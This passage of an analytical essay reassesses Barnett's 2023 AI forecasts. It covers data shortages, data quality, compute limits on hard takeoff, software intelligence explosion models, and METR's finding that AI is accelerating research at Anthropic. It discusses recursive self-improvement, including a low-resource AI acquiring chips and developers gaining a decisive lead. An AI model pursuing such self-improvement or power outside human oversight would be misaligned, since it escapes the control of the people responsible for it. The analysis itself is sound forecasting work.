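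Ho and Byrnes disagree less than they appear to, because Byrnes's 30% leaves out data and most of post-training. Byrnes also warns against double counting. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because the chips communicate poorly, and then fixes this with software, someone could count the fix as algorithmic progress even though the extra chips already account for the gain. That would inflate estimates of effective compute.

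### Will data run short?

Barnett argues that data is a lesser constraint partly because the data requirement rises as the square root of compute. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if developers increase both equally, as Hoffmann's team advised, a hundredfold rise in compute calls for only ten times the data. (With the corrected constants for the scaling law, data grows 9.4-fold.) Barnett also cites a 2022 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the internet holds enough low-quality text to sustain the trend until at least 2030 and possibly 2050.

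The data needed for training grows with the square root of compute, which delays a data shortage but can't prevent one if the supply is nearly fixed. Even on the corrected scaling law, a model that can pass for a human expert over 10,000 tokens needs about 2,500 times as much data as Chinchilla used.

Developers also now use more data than the rule implies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) note that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained by Hoffmann's standard, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. If that means 100 times the tokens per parameter, a given compute budget trains a model a tenth of the size on ten times the data.

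Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, add to the demand for data. According to the slides of a Berkeley talk, *synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), their data needs grow with their total number of parameters, although their compute depends only on the parameters in use.

Barnett also answers that developers can spend compute on generating synthetic data, and that they can train on images and video, which might improve performance on text as well. It is still unclear how far synthetic data can stretch a fixed supply of data. Patel and Han did not test it, and they regard its value as a crucial open question. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can save a great deal of compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But someone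 has to train the larger model first, so distillation does more to spread existing capabilities than to extend them.

Barnett argues that developers can handle specialised tasks through transfer, by training a model on broad data and then fine-tuning it on a narrow task. If the task is similar enough to the original data, the developer needs few specialised examples and can improve the result with more general training. GPT-4 did well on many language tasks with little task-specific training, which suggested to him that most intellectual work is similar enough. That would be enough for a large economic effect, since people can do nearly 40% of US jobs entirely from home. He was less sure about robots, because skills learned in simulation may transfer poorly to the physical world.

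Barnett also allows that some essential tasks may require scarce, high-quality data, and that automation would have to wait until somebody collected it. This exception now looks like the most important part of his discussion of data. He thought a delay of 30 years or more was implausible. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it.

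### Better data instead of more data

Barnett asks mainly whether there will be enough data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data quality has been improving all along and that forecasters have credited the resulting gains to algorithms. Millidge compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He writes that their designs and training methods are practically identical, but that Qwen3 performs far better because its developers replaced much of the random web text with material aimed at the skills people test. He describes his evidence as experience and "just vibes", and suggests testing the claim properly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

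Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind. They collected a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, compared with 3.7 times for the same change in recipe.

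The gains overlap, though. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but the two changes together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Patel and Han also think that data quality may matter less for large models because they have capacity to spare for poor material. Many improvements to recipes are meant to keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't capture.

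These results can be reconciled with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who explain most of the progress without better data, because the two groups measured different things. Gundlach's team used loss on text, which can't fairly compare models trained on different datasets, and the largest gain it found came from replacing the LSTM, a change that was over by 2019. Patel and Han studied progress from 2019 on and measured scores on tasks, where well-chosen data helps most. Architecture probably accounted for most of the earlier gains and data for most of the later ones, at least for skills that benchmarks measure.

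Developers' budgets fit this reading. In 2025 Millidge put the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at around $1 billion each. Ho wrote in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data. Some of the money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and some pays for reinforcement learning (RL) environments, simulated settings, such as a copy of a shopping website, where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Ho also observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

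Millidge sees all this effort as a reason to expect slightly longer timelines, because a system that needs experts to cover every skill by hand still lacks some basic ability to learn. This is a problem for Barnett's expectation that developers could cheaply fine-tune a large enough model for nearly any job.

### Barnett's later view

By 2025 Barnett was writing for Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces and training data with the aim of automating the whole economy. His posts there, written with his former Epoch colleagues Besiroglu and Erdil, give data a much larger role than the essay does.

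Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, ask the reader to imagine training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. Even with enough compute, there would be far too little data. They think AI agents now face the same shortage. RL tends to produce models that do well on the tasks they were trained on and poorly on others, which they call "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem".

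Barnett's change of view is clearest in a 2025 essay he wrote with Besiroglu and Erdil. *Sweatshop data is over* says that the field has historically underrated data, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and code, mainly because it had learned from language. In 2023 Barnett had cited AlphaGo Zero as one of the impressive systems that cheap compute made possible.

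The posts also estimate how much task data is missing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that models would need about 10,000 years' worth of such tasks for developers to spend as much compute on RL as on initial training. It proposes getting many of them from existing software, by asking models to rebuild a program from its specification and checking that the copy behaves identically.

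Barnett still emphasizes compute. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that data and compute are complements, so skimping on one wastes money spent on the other. They suppose that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, that each attempt produces 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15. One task then uses $480 of compute per training run, or $2,400 if developers use it in five runs. They argue that a $100 task is therefore a false economy, and they predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. In this argument, growing compute budgets make expensive data worth buying.

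Mechanize sells the environments that these posts identify as the bottleneck, which is a reason to discount their emphasis somewhat. The essay's original position may also still hold, because Mechanize tells prospective employees that AI already does part of the work of creating tasks. The more of that work AI takes over, the more developers can use compute to generate specialised data, as Barnett expected them to do with synthetic text.

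## Does a shortage of compute rule out a fast takeoff?

If compute limits AI progress, it should also limit how fast any one AI system can pull away from the rest of the world. In his essay for Epoch AI, Barnett uses this idea as his main reason for putting the chance of a hard takeoff below 20%, and as support for his claim that transformative AI (TAI) was very unlikely within four years.

### Why he expected improvement to spread

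The usual case for a hard takeoff relies on recursive self-improvement, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. An AI that is good at AI research improves itself, which makes it better at research, so the next improvement comes sooner. In the extreme version, the system surpasses everyone else within weeks.

Barnett agrees that AI will speed up AI research, but he expects it to accelerate research and development in many places at once rather than inside one system. He calls this recursive technological improvement. A clever enough program might get ahead with few resources if progress depended mostly on ideas. But if progress depends mostly on chips, the program would need a great many of them, and Barnett thinks a program that starts without power could hardly get them unless it had already taken over the semiconductor industry.

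This is a good argument against a takeoff that starts on a modest machine, but a weaker one against a takeoff at a company that already runs huge data centres, because scarce compute favours whoever has the most of it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn that if AI progress became self-reinforcing, developers with only a small lead in technical skill could gain a large lead in capability.

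### Ten million workers

To argue against TAI before May 2027, Barnett generously assumes that someone suddenly has software that can do human work as efficiently as the brain does. He then asks how many AI workers the world's existing chips could run.

In 2023 the leading AI chip was Nvidia's H100, which cost about $30,000 and performed at most 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Barnett estimated that the world had less than $75 billion worth of AI hardware on a par with it. That gives

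$75 billion ÷ $30,000 = 2.5 million chips,

2.5 million × 4 × 10^15 = 10^22 FLOP per second.

At 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain, this hardware could run 10 million AI workers. The human labour force is about 3 billion, or 300 times as many. Barnett allows for another factor of 10 to 100 because an AI could match the best human workers and never sleep, but even then the AIs would be equivalent to at most a billion human workers.

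When a reader asked where the $75 billion came from, Barnett explained that he had started with Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue, $4.28 billion, and worked back ten years, assuming that revenue had grown by about 5% a quarter and chips had improved by 7% a quarter. Converted to the equivalent value of current chips, the sales came to $56 billion, or about $70 billion including Nvidia's competitors. He also guessed that an H100's true speed was less than half the figure he had used, so the 10 million is an upper bound.

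Manufacturers would thus have to expand production at least tenfold, and a chip factory takes about three years to build. Businesses also take time to adopt a new technology, probably more than a year in this case. In the comments, Barnett gave a rough schedule: 3 to 9 months for initial training, 6 to 12 months for fine-tuning and safety evaluation, and 1 to 3 years for deployment. These add up to between 21 months and almost five years from the start of training to explosive growth.

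Barnett allowed one exception, which was that transformative growth could come very soon if superintelligence was imminent. He thought this would most likely happen through weaker AI systems speeding up technological progress first. But he called such a rapid, general speed-up "very unlikely in the next few years", citing the argument he had just made.

### Few for an economy, many for a laboratory

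Barnett argued that 10 million AI workers would be few compared with the world's labour force. In comments on the essay, Thomas Larsen and Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this is the wrong comparison for research. Larsen expected a developer to put the 10 million to work on AI itself and get compounding returns from better algorithms, long before AI had automated much of the economy. The largest figure Finnveden found for the number of machine learning researchers in the world was 300,000, and he thought the real number was below 100,000. On that estimate, the AI researchers would outnumber the human ones by more than a hundred to one.

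Finnveden added that people normally take years to learn research skills, whereas a developer would have to teach each skill to an AI only once and could then copy the AI. Robots would also matter less, since humans could move into the few industries that needed physical work. Regulation might come too late, because the AIs would work inside a handful of companies rather than across the economy.

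Another commenter used the hardware estimate to calculate that all of the world's AI chips, running for about four months, would perform 10^29 FLOP, about four orders of magnitude more than GPT-4's training took. Barnett answered that no single actor could collect that many chips. His central estimate was that one actor could get 10^20 FLOP per second, though the US government could perhaps get 10^21 if it made this a priority. He also expected developers to scale up in steps, to avoid wasting a lot of money on one failed run.

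Barnett mainly replied that his section was about deployment, not training. He thought it "at least somewhat likely" that somebody would train something close to AGI within four years, but expected many steps between that and world economic growth of 30%. This distinction defends his growth forecast but does little to defend his claim that AI was unlikely to speed up technological progress soon, because a developer can use an AI for research without deploying it to anyone.

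### Would fixed compute stop the feedback loop?

Larsen and Finnveden described a scenario that researchers now call a software intelligence explosion. AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes the systems smarter or more numerous, and the cycle speeds up while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. If compute is as important as Barnett says, the limited supply of chips should be a barrier to this cycle.

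Anson Ho explains in his 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI that the usual models depend on one number, r, the return to software research. If doubling all the research effort so far doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1. Each round of improvement comes faster than the last if r is above 1, but improvement slows down if r is below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

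Ho thinks these estimates contain two errors with opposite effects on r. They are based on efficiency rising threefold a year, while his best guess is tenfold, which would make r larger. They also count gains from bigger training runs as the result of research effort, which makes r too large. Gundlach's team found that the largest improvements in language models came from innovations whose benefit grows with compute. With compute fixed, automated researchers would have to find improvements that don't need more of it, and Ho suspects these are hard to find, since human researchers haven't already found them.

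Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this limit. They suppose that an AI's capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until training compute increases.

The size of the real effect is uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from Gundlach's results that, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 months. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from one invention, the Transformer. If the same ratio held in future, it would roughly halve r. Ho's correction for faster progress roughly doubles r, because r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain, and log 10 is about twice log 3. Together,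 the two corrections would leave r about where it was.

Forethought also suggests that scale-dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new algorithms worth using, an explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might yield many improvements that don't work today. Past progress would then be weak evidence both for and against an explosion. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he previously thought, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

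Data might be a separate limit. Forethought's article on data bottlenecks describes two ways a shortage could slow an intelligence explosion. First, AI systems understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it, and no such material will exist for a technique that an AI has just invented. Second, developers now improve their data by drawing on the knowledge of human experts, which stops working once the AI knows more than the experts. Forethought argues that both problems slow every later step about equally, so each step takes longer but can still take less time than the one before. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion.

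The argument is fairly persuasive about data, though it assumes that AI can learn to make good training material from scratch. It doesn't answer the objection about compute. Forethought concedes that scale-dependent algorithms "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion, but counts this as a compute problem rather than a data problem.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in human researchers or compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

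- the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year;
- the rise in capability from better algorithms, about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency;
- the rise in research productivity from each extra index point.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the last quantity must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

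There is little direct evidence on this, but Cunningham's team offers a rough check. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. That is below the 15% threshold, even though the engineers probably overestimated their gain. But 9% is an average over a period when the benefit was rising, so the gain per point may be closer to 15% for the latest models.

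Two months later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published more direct evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment drew on Anthropic's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) summarises the work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help.

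*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models.

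Ajeya Cotra, whose biological-anchors model Barnett's Direct Approach was meant to complement, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Capability depends on both training compute and software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Software progress requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra puts this growth in labour at 4 to 9 times after allowing for uncertainty, then settles on about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

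A tenfold gain in labour doesn't by itself carry the loop past the threshold in Cunningham's model. If labour counts for half of research effort, ten times the labour yields about 3.2 times the effort, less than the fourfold gain in the September calculation. Whether the loop passes the threshold depends on how much the *next* model adds, which nobody outside the company can yet measure. Cotra points out that simply extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year, and according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that time.

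Compute may explain more of the speed-up than METR's 80% suggests. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause, but developers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy more experimental compute to match. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. With this adjustment, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

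Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure is uncertain too. Still, Anthropic's acceleration happened while its compute was growing. The acceleration is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but we can't infer much from it about whether the speed-up would continue if compute were held fixed.

### The forecasts by December 2026

Barnett gave TAI a 1% chance of arriving in the four years to May 2027, and that forecast looks safe. He also said he would bet against world growth above 30% in each year from 2023 to 2026. World output is still growing at roughly 3% a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI's measured contribution to output remains small, and cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Barnett deserves only modest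 credit for this, since few economists would have predicted anything else.

Barnett's reasoning about hardware has become outdated faster than his forecast. Cunningham's team cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If it has done so since May 2023, it is now roughly 65 times larger. Barnett's method would then give 650 million potential AI workers instead of 10 million, and the human labour force would be less than 5 times larger than that, instead of 300 times. At the same growth rate, the gap would close in early 2028. These figures start from his upper bound, but they show that manufacturers have met his condition of at least a tenfold expansion. The lack of software that can do most human jobs, together with slow adoption, is now a bigger obstacle to explosive growth than a shortage of chips.

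Barnett was somewhat too optimistic about the size of training runs. Soon after publishing the essay, he wrote that he had become more optimistic about a run of 10^28 FLOP before 2026 and one of 10^30 before 2030. Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in preview in April 2026, and one outside analyst guesses from the company's overall supply of compute that it took about 10^27 FLOP to train. That would be a tenth of Barnett's first figure, and later than its deadline. It would also be 50 times the largest run of 2023, or growth of about 3.5-fold a year. Barnett had said he wouldn't be very surprised if growth of about 4.2-fold a year continued for four more years, so the actual trend is close to what he thought possible.

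The robotics forecast isn't due yet. Barnett said he would be impressed by robots that worked reliably on many kinds of tasks, in varied and uncontrolled settings, at the speed of human workers. He didn't expect such robots until the end of the 2020s.

His claim that AI was very unlikely to speed up technology within a few years has held up less well. It may still be literally true, because he was writing about technological progress in general, while METR's finding covers one company's work on AI, measured mostly on tasks with clear answers. But he used the claim to dismiss the route by which superintelligence might arrive early, and that route needs only AI research to accelerate. METR estimates that AI research at Anthropic was accelerating within three and a half years of the essay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with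 the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cunningham's team describes how Barnett's two predictions could diverge in this way. AI might improve quickly at narrow, easily checked work such as optimising algorithms, which is enough to accelerate AI research, while improving slowly at the broader skills that most jobs need. Forethought expects those broader skills to follow soon after. If a thousand people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI developers would have more than 300 years of experience of every job. Forethought guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. That depends on companies agreeing to share their data, and on a learning method that doesn't exist yet.
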